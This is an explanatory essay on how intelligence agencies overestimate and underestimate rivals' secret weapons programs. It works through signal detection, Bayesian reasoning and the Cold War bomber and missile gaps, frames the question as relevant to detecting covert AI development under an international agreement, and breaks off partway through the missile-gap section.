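# Overestimates and Underestimates of Rival Weapons Programs and Trust in Detecting Rival AI Development

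## How states estimate hidden weapons programs, and the two ways they go wrong

Governments try to learn what weapons their rivals are building in secret, and they have often been wrong. They overestimate a program when they judge it to be larger, faster or more advanced than it is, and underestimate it when they make the opposite mistake. In the 1950s US agencies credited the Soviet Union with bombers and missiles that it never built. They later largely missed its biological weapons program. In Iraq they made both errors, overlooking a nuclear program before 1991 and describing in 2002 an arsenal that did not exist.

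States that agreed to limit the development of artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same difficulty. Each would want to know whether a rival was running a covert AI project, meaning AI development hidden from other states, in particular in breach of an agreement. Its government would have to decide how much to trust its intelligence services when they reported nothing and how much to trust them when they raised an alarm. A service can deserve a good deal of trust in one case and very little in the other.

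### Collecting the evidence

States watch each other mainly through national technical means, their own satellites, sensors and intercepts, which need no cooperation from the rival. How well these work depends heavily on the physical size of what they are looking for. *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a report by the U.S. National Research Council, covers the nuclear case. A reactor that makes plutonium for about ten bombs a year gives off as much heat as a small city, which infrared sensors on satellites can detect. A centrifuge plant that enriches uranium for ten bombs a year needs about 10,000 square meters of floor and 300 kilowatts of power, much like an ordinary large commercial building. Finished weapons are even harder to find, because a building the size of a house can hold hundreds of them and sensors can detect their radiation only from about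 100 meters or less.

People fill some of the gaps. The National Research Council judged informants the surest way to find a secret store of weapons, and a big program has more people who might talk. South Africa's bomb project reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its life. Defectors, travelers and published papers also provide information, as do on-site inspections, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a facility with the host's consent. Inspectors who wipe a wall with filter paper can find particles that reveal uranium enrichment, but they first have to know which building to visit.

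### From evidence to a joint estimate

Analysts then turn these fragments into a judgment. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who became the CIA's chief estimator, illustrated three kinds of statement they make by imagining an officer reporting on aerial photographs. The officer first describes a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which the camera recorded. He then says it is almost certainly a military airfield. The rival knows the field's purpose, but the officer has to infer it from the aircraft and buildings. Finally, he predicts that the rival will probably extend the runways and make the field a strategic base. Perhaps nobody knows whether that is true, because the rival may not have decided.

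In the United States, the most authoritative product of this work is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' joint written judgment on a question. *The 2007 NIE on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* (Treverton, 2013) describes how officials produce one. An officer of the National Intelligence Council, which brings the agencies' analysts together, writes terms of reference that set the questions, and the agencies comment on them. One or more analysts then write a draft. Agency representatives go through it line by line, those who collected the intelligence review its sources, and the heads of the agencies approve the result. The process usually takes at least several months.

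Agencies that still disagree can record their dissent. In Cold War estimates, according to a CIA documentary history (1996), the main text gave the judgment of the Director of Central Intelligence, and a dissenting agency explained its objection, usually in a footnote. A reader who skipped the footnotes could easily mistake a disputed number for a settled one. Joint assessments also depend on the agencies taking part. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) reported that the CIA stopped co-authoring the council's assessments in 2025, which reduced the number of joint reports. The CIA has since resumed work on some of them.

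Analysts can also agree on the wording of an estimate but disagree about what it means. In a 1951 estimate, the agencies called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent asked the board members who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Analytic Standards* (2015) now ties such words to numerical ranges, with "likely" meaning 55 to 80 percent.

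The rules also separate a judgment's likelihood from its confidence level, which is an agency's label for how well its evidence supports the judgment. In the 2007 Iran estimate, high confidence generally meant high-quality information or a question that allowed a solid answer. Moderate confidence meant credible and plausible information without enough corroboration, and low confidence meant fragmentary or questionable information. The agencies had high confidence that Iran halted its nuclear weapons work in 2003 and that the halt lasted several years, but the Department of Energy and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire program.

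It is doubtful that readers can rely much on these labels. Researchers at the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence officers, complained in a paper released in 2024 that agencies had never agreed on the criteria for assigning them and that most products seemed to default to "moderate". "High confidence" is also not a detection probability, which is the chance that a program would be noticed within a stated time if it existed.

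### Does it exist, how big is it, how big will it be?

An estimate of a hidden program usually has to cover whether the program exists, how large it is now and how large it will be in, say, five years. An intelligence service can get one of these right and another wrong. The National Research Council concluded that US intelligence had learned of every known foreign nuclear weapons effort relatively early but had often got dates and quantities wrong. Iraq's program before 1991 casts some doubt on the claim of early detection. American analysts had identified the main Soviet facilities by 1948, but the first Soviet test, in August 1949, came sooner than most of them expected. They spotted China's uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before China's first test, but they underestimated its capacity and thought it was three years away from operating.

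A rival's current arsenal is easier to estimate than its future one, but still hard. In August 1950, CIA analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 atomic bombs, but Raymond Garthoff points out in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* that it had no stockpile of ready weapons that year.

Better photographs improve a forecast only up to a point. An analyst who has measured a factory can work out the most it could produce. Whether the rival will run it at full capacity depends on what its leaders want, what they can afford and what they decide next year, so the analyst has to assume something about their intentions. The 2007 Iran estimate acknowledged in its scope note that a ten-year horizon suited capabilities better than intentions. The "missile gap" came partly from a wrong assumption about Soviet intentions, because Soviet leaders had chosen to wait for a better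 missile.

These assumptions did not always inflate the threat. Garthoff lists an underestimate of the Soviet medium bomber force from 1954 to 1957, as well as overestimates of the submarine force in 1955–57.

### Misses and false alarms

An estimate can be wrong in two ways about whether a weapons program exists. A miss is a failure to notice a program that exists, and a false alarm is a report of a program that does not. Psychologists study the relation between these errors using signal detection theory. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) explains that accuracy depends on how well the evidence distinguishes between the two possibilities and on how much evidence a person demands before answering yes. *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance* (McClelland, 2011) applies the theory to intelligence analysis.

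An accounting example from the National Research Council shows how a lower threshold for raising an alarm catches more cheating but also produces more false accusations. Suppose a country holds 100 tons of nuclear material, and inspectors can estimate the total to within 2 tons 95 percent of the time. They raise an alarm only when the country's declaration falls more than 2 tons short of their estimate. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, they will accuse an honest country about 2 percent of the time, and a country hiding 2 tons will escape detection half the time. If they instead act on a shortfall of 1 ton, they will catch the country hiding 2 tons about 84 percent of the time, but they will also accuse the honest country about 16 percent of the time.

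Only the threshold at which the inspectors raise an alarm has changed here; the evidence is the same. They need better measurements to make both errors rarer. If they halved their margin of error to 1 ton and still acted on a 1-ton shortfall, they would catch the cheat about 98 percent of the time and accuse the honest country about 2 percent of the time.

Nuclear inspectorates have had to address this tradeoff formally. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts how advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, tried to quantify its goals. Their list included both the risk of detection and the probability of raising a false alarm.

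### How far silence reassures and an alarm convinces

Three numbers are enough to work out what a government should believe after its services report. Let p be the prior, the chance it gave the program before any report came in. Let d be the detection probability, and let f be the false-alarm rate, the chance that the services would report a program over the same period if there were none. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance that the program exists:

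After silence: p(1−d) / [p(1−d) + (1−p)(1−f)]

After an alarm: pd / [pd + (1−p)f]

In an illustrative case that describes no real service, a program exists in 20 percent of situations (p = 0.2), the services detect 90 percent of programs (d = 0.9), and they raise a false alarm in 5 percent of situations without one (f = 0.05). Out of 1,000 situations, 200 contain a program, and the services detect 180 of these and miss 20. In the 800 without a program, they raise 40 false alarms and stay silent 760 times. The services are therefore silent in 780 situations, about 3 percent of which contain a program. They raise 220 alarms, about 82 percent of which are genuine.

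Changing one input at a time shows what each kind of trust depends on.

| Inputs | Chance of a program after silence | Chance of a program after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2, d = 0.9, f = 0.05 | 3% | 82% |
| Weaker detection: d = 0.5 | 12% | 71% |
| More false alarms: f = 0.3 | 3% | 43% |
| Program less likely at the outset: p = 0.02 | 0.2% | 27% |

Weaker detection more than quadruples the chance that a rival has a program when the service has raised no alarm, but only modestly lowers the chance that an alarm is correct. A higher false-alarm rate barely changes the risk when there is no alarm, but it reduces the chance that an alarm is correct from a convincing level to below 50%. Both probabilities also depend on the prior. With p at 0.02, a service with the same detection and false-alarm rates is wrong in most of the alarms it raises, because there are so few real programs to find.

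People easily confuse the chance that inspectors would detect cheating with the chance that a state is complying. The National Research Council warned against this with an example in which missile inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a particular kind of cheating. If they find nothing, how sure they should be of compliance also depends on how likely they thought cheating was beforehand. If they had put that chance at 10 percent, a clean result should leave them about 99 percent sure of compliance, not 90.

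In practice, governments are not given the values of d and f, which also vary within a single service. An IAEA study cited by the National Research Council considered a network of 26 air-sampling stations in part of the Middle East, with the false-alarm rate set at 5 percent. Plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel leak a telltale gas, and the network would have a 95 percent chance of detecting one across 85 percent of the area most likely to contain such a plant. For centrifuge plants, it would have that chance across only 2 percent. A good record of detecting one kind of program may therefore be little evidence of an ability to detect another.

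### The insurance argument and Garthoff's objection

If both errors are unavoidable, someone has to choose which to risk more often. Cold War estimators leaned toward the worst plausible case. As Garthoff reconstructs their reasoning, underestimating the gravest threat could lead to disaster and defeat, while overestimating it would only give the country more protection than it needed.

This is a reasonable rule for making decisions. If being caught unprepared is twenty times as bad as preparing for a threat that never comes, it makes sense to prepare whenever the chance of the threat exceeds about 5 percent. But that justifies acting on a small probability, not reporting it as a large one. Garthoff adds that it was up to policymakers to choose whether to plan for the most likely threat or the most dangerous one. When estimators hedged on their behalf, a president could not tell how much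 of the figure came from evidence and how much from caution, and might well add more caution of his own.

His deeper objection is that an overestimate made as insurance can provoke the buildup it predicts. The estimators treated Soviet forces and intentions as fixed facts. Garthoff argues that Soviet forces and intentions were partly reactions to American policy, so US estimates, and the weapons the United States built in response to them, helped to shape the threat. One side arms against forces that do not exist, and the other sees the new weapons and arms in turn. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) similarly warns that intelligence predictions can become self-fulfilling or self-defeating, which also makes it hard for agencies to learn from their record.

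This objection is stronger the more the rival reacts. If Soviet planners would have built the same forces whatever Washington did, the overestimates did little more than waste money. If they were watching American programs closely, the overestimates were never "only extra insurance," because an American buildup could prompt a Soviet one. The insurance argument ignores that reaction, which does more harm than the wasted money when both sides are racing.

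### Why agreements depend on trust in detection

A state that limits its weapons by treaty is relying on its ability to detect cheating by the other side. According to the CIA history, growing confidence in technical monitoring from the mid-1960s made the arms competition cheaper and more restrained, and made it possible to agree on limits.

A state that doubts its own detection can ask for more inspection. In the National Research Council's example, a country secretly puts extra warheads on 100 of its 500 missiles. Ten random inspections a year would have about a 90 percent chance of exposing this within one year and 99 percent within two. Those figures apply to declared missiles at bases inspectors can visit. For undeclared sites, inspectors still depend on satellites, intercepts and informants, and a host may refuse the wider access that would make up for weak intelligence.

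The state can also refuse to sign a treaty, or to ratify one it has signed. In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty banning all nuclear test explosions. Senators doubted that the United States could keep its own weapons reliable without testing. Pierce Corden recounts that they also questioned whether anyone could verify the ban, and what harm undetected cheating might do.

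## The bomber gap, 1954–1958

In the mid-1950s many American officials and journalists believed that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in heavy bombers, the aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons between continents. This supposed Soviet lead, known as the "bomber gap", did not exist. The Soviet Union did have a heavy bomber program, so the error was an overestimate rather than a false alarm, but US agencies' forecasts did not come close to the program's real size until the end of 1958.

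### Ten aircraft over Moscow

At the May Day parade of 1954, the Soviet Air Force showed a single new four-engine jet bomber, which Americans later called the Bison. A year later, observers watching rehearsals for the 1955 parade saw as many as ten flying together. US agencies had not expected series production to start until the third quarter of 1955.

Officials briefed the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security policy, on 27 April. Their paper, the National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), contains the Air Force's first calculation. Analysts reasoned that if ten Bison bombers could fly at once, at least 17 had to exist. In that case, production had probably begun in August 1954, and the Soviets would have built 55 by the end of 1955. The analysts then assumed that output would rise to 13 a month, for a total of 247 by the end of 1957.

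Rain cancelled the May Day air parade, but photographs of the rehearsals showed that at least 13 Bisons had flown. In the CIA's *May Day Fly-By Rained Out* (1955), a briefing of 5 May, officials compared the Soviet program with the American B-52 program and judged it "a good bit ahead of ours".

In the best-known episode, at the Aviation Day air show in July, ten Bisons flew past the stand, circled out of sight and came back in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a historical introduction to the declassified estimates, analysts who applied the usual serviceability rates could infer a fleet of up to 40.

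By then the alarm was public. In May the trade magazine *Aviation Week* had written that Soviet progress shocked US military leaders and that civilian officials kept misreading the intelligence. The story reached New Zealand readers in *New Russian Planes* (Papers Past). Members of Congress called for investigations. Early in 1956 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force chief of staff, told the Senate that Bisons already outnumbered American B-52s. The CIA's 1992 history of the U-2 spy plane quotes his forecast that the Soviets would keep this lead "if they keep on the production curve we are now predicting".

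A Senate subcommittee under Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the Air Force, concluded that the United States had too few modern long-range jet bombers. It also complained of a tendency to ignore or underestimate Soviet military progress (*The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). In fact, the official forecast of Soviet heavy bombers was several times too high.

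### How the forecast reached 700

The trick at the July air show can't explain the whole error, because the agencies had finished their joint estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Soviet Courses of Action Through 1960* (1955), on 17 May. They already expected the Soviet Union to have 700 heavy bombers by mid-1959: 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, a new turboprop bomber. They estimated that it had about 20 of each at the time.

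Inferring the number of existing aircraft from the number seen therefore added fairly little error. Photographs confirmed 13 Bisons within about a week of the Air Force's inference that there were 17. The July display may have inflated the count for a while, but a few dozen extra aircraft could not account for the difference between a small force and one of 700.

Analysts then erred badly in estimating factory output from existing aircraft. They assumed that a handful of early bombers marked the start of a production line that would keep speeding up. By mid-1957 the Soviets had built about 65 Bisons, only ten more than the Air Force had expected by the end of 1955. Counting from the 13 that the cameras recorded, the Soviets had built roughly two a month, compared with the forecast of 13 a month.

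The forecast did not fall as quickly as slow production warranted, because the agencies had also assumed how many bombers the Soviet Union needed. In the May 1955 estimate, they admitted they had "no firm intelligence" on the planned mix of long-range aircraft. They assumed that the authorized size of the long-range force would stay the same, that the Bear was in series production, and that the Soviet Union was putting a major effort into building a massive force for intercontinental attack.

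Their table shows how much the estimate depended on these assumptions. The bombers add up to exactly 1,400 in every year from 1955 to 1960. As 1,160 old piston-engine bombers retired, new aircraft replaced them, until heavy bombers made up half the force and jet medium bombers the other half. The analysts reached the figure of 700 heavy bombers by dividing up a force whose total size they had fixed in advance.

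In March 1956 the agencies explained their reasoning more fully in another estimate, which the CIA has reprinted. They wrote that current evidence was too fragmentary to support a forecast three years ahead, so they also relied on judgments of how Soviet leaders might see their future requirements. They expected those leaders to consider it essential to be able to attack American nuclear forces, to depend mainly on aircraft to do it, and therefore to put a substantial effort into building long-range bombers. The agencies again forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears, this time for mid-1959.

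They estimated 700 bombers but listed reasons this might be wrong. One was that the Soviet Union might prefer to concentrate on missiles, and by the late 1950s it had done so.

### Tankers, medium bombers and mirror-imaging

The agencies also overestimated the number of Soviet tankers, the aircraft that refuel bombers in flight. Garthoff reports that in 1954 they expected the Soviet Union to have 850 tankers by 1959, although its air force had no experience of aerial refueling. In 1956 they still expected 350 to 400 by 1960–61, but the Soviets acquired about 70.

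Most Soviet bombers could not reach targets in the United States and return without refueling. Analysts assumed that Soviet planners wanted tankers to solve this problem, as American planners would have. In the March 1956 estimate, the agencies acknowledged that they had no evidence of Soviet refueling beyond the experimental stage, but judged that by 1959 the Soviets could have enough refueling capability for attacks on the United States.

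The agencies made the opposite error with medium bombers, which they underestimated. From 1954 to early 1957 they expected the Soviet force of jet medium bombers, mainly the twin-engine Badger, to level off at about 700. Garthoff writes that by 1960 there were more than twice that many. These aircraft could reach the United States only on one-way flights, but they could strike Western Europe and the American bases around the Soviet Union.

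Garthoff traces both the tanker error and the medium-bomber error to mirror-imaging, the assumption that a rival has the priorities one would have in its place. American planners thought first about war between the two homelands and regarded Europe and Asia as "peripheral" theaters. Soviet leaders faced American and allied nuclear forces near their borders, so they had good reason to want many shorter-range bombers and less reason than Americans supposed to want hundreds of intercontinental ones.

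Because analysts worked with a fixed total of 1,400 bombers, overestimating the number of heavy bombers led them to underestimate the number of medium bombers. Their estimate of the overall force was much better than their estimate of its parts. In mid-1957 they credited the Soviets with just over 1,500 bombers, but more than half of these were Badgers and fewer than a tenth were likely to be heavy.

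When the Bear first appeared in April 1955, the officials who briefed the National Security Council could not explain why the Soviets would build a turboprop heavy bomber when they already had a jet one, the Bison. They thought a large cargo plane that could serve as a tanker "would seem a more urgent Soviet military need". As late as 1957 the agencies expected the Bison to make up most of the heavy bomber force, but the Bear became its mainstay and stayed in service throughout the Cold War.

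Two other possible explanations are the estimators' caution and the Air Force's interest in a larger budget. The estimators' habit of assuming the worst helps to explain their figures for heavy bombers and tankers, but a cautious analyst is unlikely to have halved the figure for medium bombers. The budget explanation is harder to dismiss, because the Air Force produced the original projections and wanted more bombers of its own, and Soviet intercontinental bombers were a better argument for B-52s than medium bombers were. But the CIA accepted the projections in 1955, and so did the other agencies, which had nothing to gain from a larger Air Force budget.

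Howard Stoertz, who joined the staff of the CIA's Board of National Estimates in 1956, rejected the charge of bad faith. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he recalled that Air Force officers believed, as professionals, that it was sensible for a big country to build a large intercontinental strike force. Stoertz was mostly discussing later disputes over missiles, but the description fits the bomber estimates too. It suggests that budget motives and mirror-imaging are hard to separate, because an officer who sincerely believes in heavy bombers will both ask for them and expect the enemy to want them.

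### Nine bases and one factory

President Eisenhower approved U-2 flights over the Soviet Union largely to settle such claims about bombers and missiles. The U-2 was built to take photographs from altitudes that Soviet fighters could not reach. The first two flights, on 4 and 5 July 1956, covered several major airfields and the Fili plant in Moscow, where workers assembled the Bison. Three more followed by 10 July. The CIA had assured Eisenhower that Soviet radar would probably not track the planes, but the Soviet government then protested, and he halted the flights.

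Photo interpreters worked on the film until the end of August. The Air Force had claimed almost 100 Bisons, but there were none at any of the nine long-range bomber bases in the pictures. According to the CIA history, this ended the controversy over Soviet bomber strength. But the pictures were incomplete evidence about the whole fleet. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* notes that the empty bases alone did not rule out Soviet production. There were in fact Bisons elsewhere. In March 1956 the agencies had counted about 25 home bases for long-range bombers. If the Soviets had kept all their Bisons at three of those bases, photographing nine at random would have missed all the Bisons about a quarter of the time.

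Aircraft plants gave a firmer check on bomber numbers, because they leave traces of their total output wherever the aircraft are based. The CIA's analysts combined U-2 photographs of the plants with other technical intelligence. By November 1957 the agencies had "unusually good evidence" on the one plant known to make Bisons, according to the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies 1957-1962* (1957). The evidence indicated that the plant had built 65 Bisons by the middle of that year, with about 50 in operational units. The agencies also estimated that about 40 Bears were in service.

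But other, weaker evidence suggested that as many as 90 Bisons were in service, which would have required a second plant. The agencies conceded that they had almost no evidence of one, but they allowed for the possibility by giving a range of 90 to 150 heavy bombers and tankers for mid-1957. They also concluded that Soviet planners had probably chosen a modest program because heavy bombers were expensive and better weapons were coming, which now looks like the right explanation for the low output. They nevertheless forecast 400 to 600 by 1960.

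| Date of joint estimate | Soviet heavy bombers expected by mid-1960 |
|---|---|
| May 1955 | 700 |
| August 1956 | About 800 |
| November 1957 | 400–600, including tankers |
| December 1958 | 100–200, including tankers |

According to Garthoff, the Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 others configured as tankers.

### Why the correction took so long

The highest forecast came out a month after the first U-2 flights, before the interpreters had finished analyzing the film. In January 1957 the CIA (1957) repeated in a special estimate the old warning against forecasting from present indications alone. By May the Board of National Estimates had become aware of a problem. In the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957), it put 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in service, while the previous estimate had projected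 about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears for mid-1957. The Board noted that the Soviet program had "again lagged behind our estimates" and that the expected 800 bombers now looked doubtful.

The board still preferred to wait for the next annual estimate. It could have agreed on a lower current count at once, but it wanted several more months of evidence on the future force and doubted that it should revise one military forecast apart from the others. This caution was understandable, but it left in circulation a number that the board no longer believed.

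When the agencies did revise the estimate, they disagreed. In November 1957, the intelligence chiefs of the Army and the Joint Staff objected that even the lower figures required an increase in production that nobody had seen. The Air Force thought the figures were too low, because it counted all the aircraft in them as bombers and wanted to add 300 to 500 tankers by 1961. The Army and the Joint Staff were closer to the truth. A year later, the agencies had concluded that the Soviets had probably given up a rapid buildup of their existing heavy bombers, as John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, pointed out in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*.

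Secrecy slowed the correction too. The CIA's security office restricted access to U-2 photographs so tightly that many analysts never saw them, and it kept the information out of the agency's publications. When the CIA began giving Congress lower, more accurate production figures in November 1956, it could not reveal their source, so Congress had no way to tell that they were better than the old ones. Some members suspected that the Air Force had inflated the old figures to get more money, while others suspected that the White House had ordered lower ones to save money.

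### What the United States had already built

Advocates of air power were already warning of a bomber gap in 1948, when a presidential commission called for 120 more bombers than President Truman thought advisable (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). By May 1955, the United States had about 1,500 B-47 jet medium bombers, according to the *Aviation Week* story. U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that month that the Soviet Union had about 200 jet medium bombers and 40 heavy ones. The alarm was about one class of aircraft in which the Soviets seemed to be gaining, at a time when the United States held a large overall lead.

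The July 1955 air show strengthened the campaign for faster bomber production. It is difficult to establish how many extra bombers the United States built because of the overestimate. The U-2 evidence limited the damage by allowing the White House to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s to "catch up".

Stoertz recalled that the expected bombers failed to appear just as evidence of Soviet missile work was growing. Analysts remained convinced of the assumption behind the bomber forecasts, that Soviet leaders were determined to bring the United States under threat of attack, and concluded that those leaders had shifted their priority from bombers to missiles.

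## The missile gap, 1957–1961

As the expected bombers failed to appear, American fears shifted to intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union to the United States and which nobody could then shoot down. From 1957 to 1961, many officials and politicians believed in a "missile gap", meaning that the Soviet Union was building far more ICBMs than the United States. The Soviet program was real, but they had again overestimated it, as the Soviet Union had only four ICBM launchers in mid-1961.

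### A good forecast abandoned

The first estimates were nearly right. In 1954 and 1955 radar stations in Turkey began to pick up Soviet missile tests, and German scientists who had worked on Soviet rockets after the war described the program when they came home. According to Garthoff, between October 1954 and March 1957 the agencies expected the first operational ICBMs in 1960 or 1961. The Soviet Union had its four launchers by mid-1960.

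In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an ICBM, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In December US intelligence agencies brought their expected date for the first operational Soviet ICBMs forward to 1958 or 1959. They also estimated that the Soviets could have 100 by mid-1959 and as many as 500 by mid-1961.

The launches were good evidence that the rocket worked, so some revision was reasonable, but they revealed very little about factories or launch sites. In a 1968 review for the CIA, filed with the agency's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), Stoertz wrote that the United States could not get evidence on ICBM production at the time, or effectively monitor the vast areas where the missiles might be. The estimators relied on indirect signs, such as Soviet progress with shorter-range missiles and the cutback in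 bombers.

The figure of 500 may have come from the bomber forecasts. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA volume on the controversy, the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that analysts had believed the Soviet Union needed about 500 intercontinental bombers to hit its American targets. When the bombers did not appear, he writes, Air Force Intelligence changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" and kept the number. This account is somewhat too simple, because the agencies were still forecasting hundreds of heavy bombers in November 1957, but one belief about Soviet goals could have produced both figures.

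The 1957 figure described what the Soviets could build. Until February 1960, the agencies did not forecast what the Soviets probably would build. They then predicted 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, which was still at least 35 times too high.

| Date of forecast | Forecast for | ICBM launchers expected | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Mid-1959 | 100 | 4 at most |
| December 1957 | Mid-1961 | Up to 500 | 4 |
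| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 200 (Army and Navy), 400 (CIA), 700 (Air Force) | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1964 | Up to 400 (CIA), 850 (Air Force) | 209 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1966 | 1,450 (Air Force) | Not reached until 1971 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | 91 |

The count of 209 is Garthoff's figure for the level at which the force settled in 1963–65, before a new buildup began.

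### The Air Force, the CIA, the Army and the Navy

By August 1960 the agencies disagreed so much that they printed three possible Soviet programs side by side and let each intelligence chief pick one. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, reproduced by the State Department's Office of the Historian, lists their choices. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, chose the program that reached 400 launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force chose 700 and the Army and Navy chose 200. The State Department and the Joint Staff placed themselves between the CIA and the Air Force.

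The agencies had the same evidence, but it was inconclusive. They acknowledged that they could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range or any training of missile troops. Their estimates therefore depended heavily on what each agency thought Soviet leaders wanted.

The agencies had tried to infer Soviet goals by calculating how many missiles the Soviet Union would need to cripple the bases of the Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force. In the estimate of February 1960, the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, they concluded that 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 would very probably be enough. But some American bombers and submarines would survive to retaliate, and only a crash program could produce that many missiles in time. The agencies saw no sign of such a program, so they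 expected a smaller force, large enough to deter an American attack or to strike first if one seemed imminent. The head of Air Force Intelligence dissented, arguing that the Soviet Union wanted "decisive military superiority" and would build accordingly. By August the agencies had concluded that such calculations varied too much with their assumptions to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals.

Each service's view also suited its budget interests. The Air Force wanted a large missile force, while the Army and Navy were competing with it for money. Kaplan writes that few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the Army and Navy's low figures seriously, partly for this reason and partly because the head of Navy intelligence had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had an atomic bomb. The Army and Navy were closest to the truth, although it was reasonable to be suspicious of them. According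 to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), their 1960 forecast for mid-1961 was 50 launchers, compared with 150 from the CIA and 200 from the Air Force.

The CIA's forecast fell between the Air Force's and those of the Army and Navy, but it was still nearly 40 times too high. It led to much the same conclusion as the Air Force's, that the Soviets could severely damage most American bomber bases by the end of 1961. Only the Army and Navy figures implied that the bombers were safe for the time being.

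### Six tests, then a pause

Some of the best evidence came from monitoring Soviet test flights. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM tests, none of them recent. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for Convair, the maker of the American Atlas missile, thought this was impossible. Convair had found that a missile needed at least 20 tests to be considered reliable, so he reasoned that a country about to deploy 100 missiles must have run more than six. Lanphier went to Senator Stuart Symington, who had led the inquiry into the bomber gap, and together they told Dulles that his staff were misleading him. Dulles had an Air Force colonel look for the missing tests, but the colonel found none. One explanation for the disagreement was that Lanphier's sources had counted tests of shorter-range missiles.

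Lanphier was right that six tests did not fit a forecast of 100 missiles. He trusted the forecast and concluded that the test count was wrong. Over the following months, Dulles and his staff reluctantly concluded that the forecast was wrong.

The agencies also disagreed about what the long pause in testing in 1958–59 meant. Garthoff writes that the Air Force took it as a sign that the missile had no remaining problems and that the Soviets were already deploying it rapidly. The CIA, Army and Navy thought that Soviet engineers had run into trouble. The pause was consistent with both explanations, so it was weak evidence for either. But if the Air Force was right, there should also have been launch sites under construction, and nobody had found any.

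Testing picked up again in 1959, and analysts took this, too, as a sign of deployment. In August Dulles convened a panel of outside missile experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft. The panel had expected 30 to 40 tests by then, but there had been 25. It concluded that the program was moving at a "deliberate" pace, which ended talk of a crash effort. But because the Soviets were still testing their first ICBM and showed no sign of having another, the panel did not doubt that they would deploy it. That assumption was the central mistake in the forecasts, and more careful counting of tests could not have corrected it.

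### Looking for launch sites

Early in 1960 a committee from several agencies reviewed every suspected ICBM site in the Soviet Union. The Air Force had not shared its list of suspected sites, so the committee had to ask for it. According to Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter's history of the search, which Bird and Bird also include, the committee evaluated about 95 places. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. It classed none as probable and four as possible, and doubted or could not decide about the rest.

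The CIA's leading missile analysts, Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, found this baffling. They had asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles, and Inlow worked out that a force of 500 would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. An effort of that size should have been detectable in many ways besides photography.

Yet the estimators decided, in Stoertz's words, that the absence of firm evidence "could not be interpreted to mean absence of deployment". They had some reason for this, since U-2 spy planes had not photographed large parts of the country and President Eisenhower had stopped the flights for 16 months during the controversy. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended for good.

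A search that finds no launchers can be strong evidence against a large missile force while leaving a small one quite possible. Suppose the Soviet Union had 160 launchers in 20 groups of eight, scattered at random across the likely areas. Clear photographs of a tenth of those areas would miss all 20 groups about 12 percent of the time, and photographs of half would miss them all about once in a million times. If the Soviet Union had only one group, photographs of half the areas would miss it half the time.

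The real search was harder than this, because interpreters did not yet know what an operational Soviet site looked like. Still, the Army's intelligence chief made roughly this argument in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate. He objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that the other agencies had overestimated the force by rejecting that evidence as insufficient. By contrast, Kaplan writes that some officers on the Strategic Air Command's intelligence staff gave briefings on missiles hidden in barns and medieval monasteries, a theory that could not be disproved by failing to find missiles.

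The agencies could also have declined to give a number. In a draft briefing note of February 1961, Sherman Kent called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal". He wrote that the agencies would have waited for more evidence on a less important weapon, but that the Soviet ICBM was too dangerous for them to avoid giving numbers.

### Khrushchev's boasts and the 1960 election

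The Soviet government encouraged the error. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that the country had organized mass production of ICBMs. CIA analysts examined such statements that June and accepted this one as fact.

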